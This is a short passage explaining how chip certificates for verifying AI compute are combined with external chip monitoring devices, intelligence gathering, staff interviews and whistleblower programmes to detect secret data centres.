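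Certificates can't reveal a secret data centre whose chips never report, so Baker and colleagues combine them with other methods, including devices that monitor the chips from outside, intelligence gathering, staff interviews and whistleblower protection. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. A whistleblower programme needs no new chips, but it fails if nobody who knows about the secret data centre comes forward.
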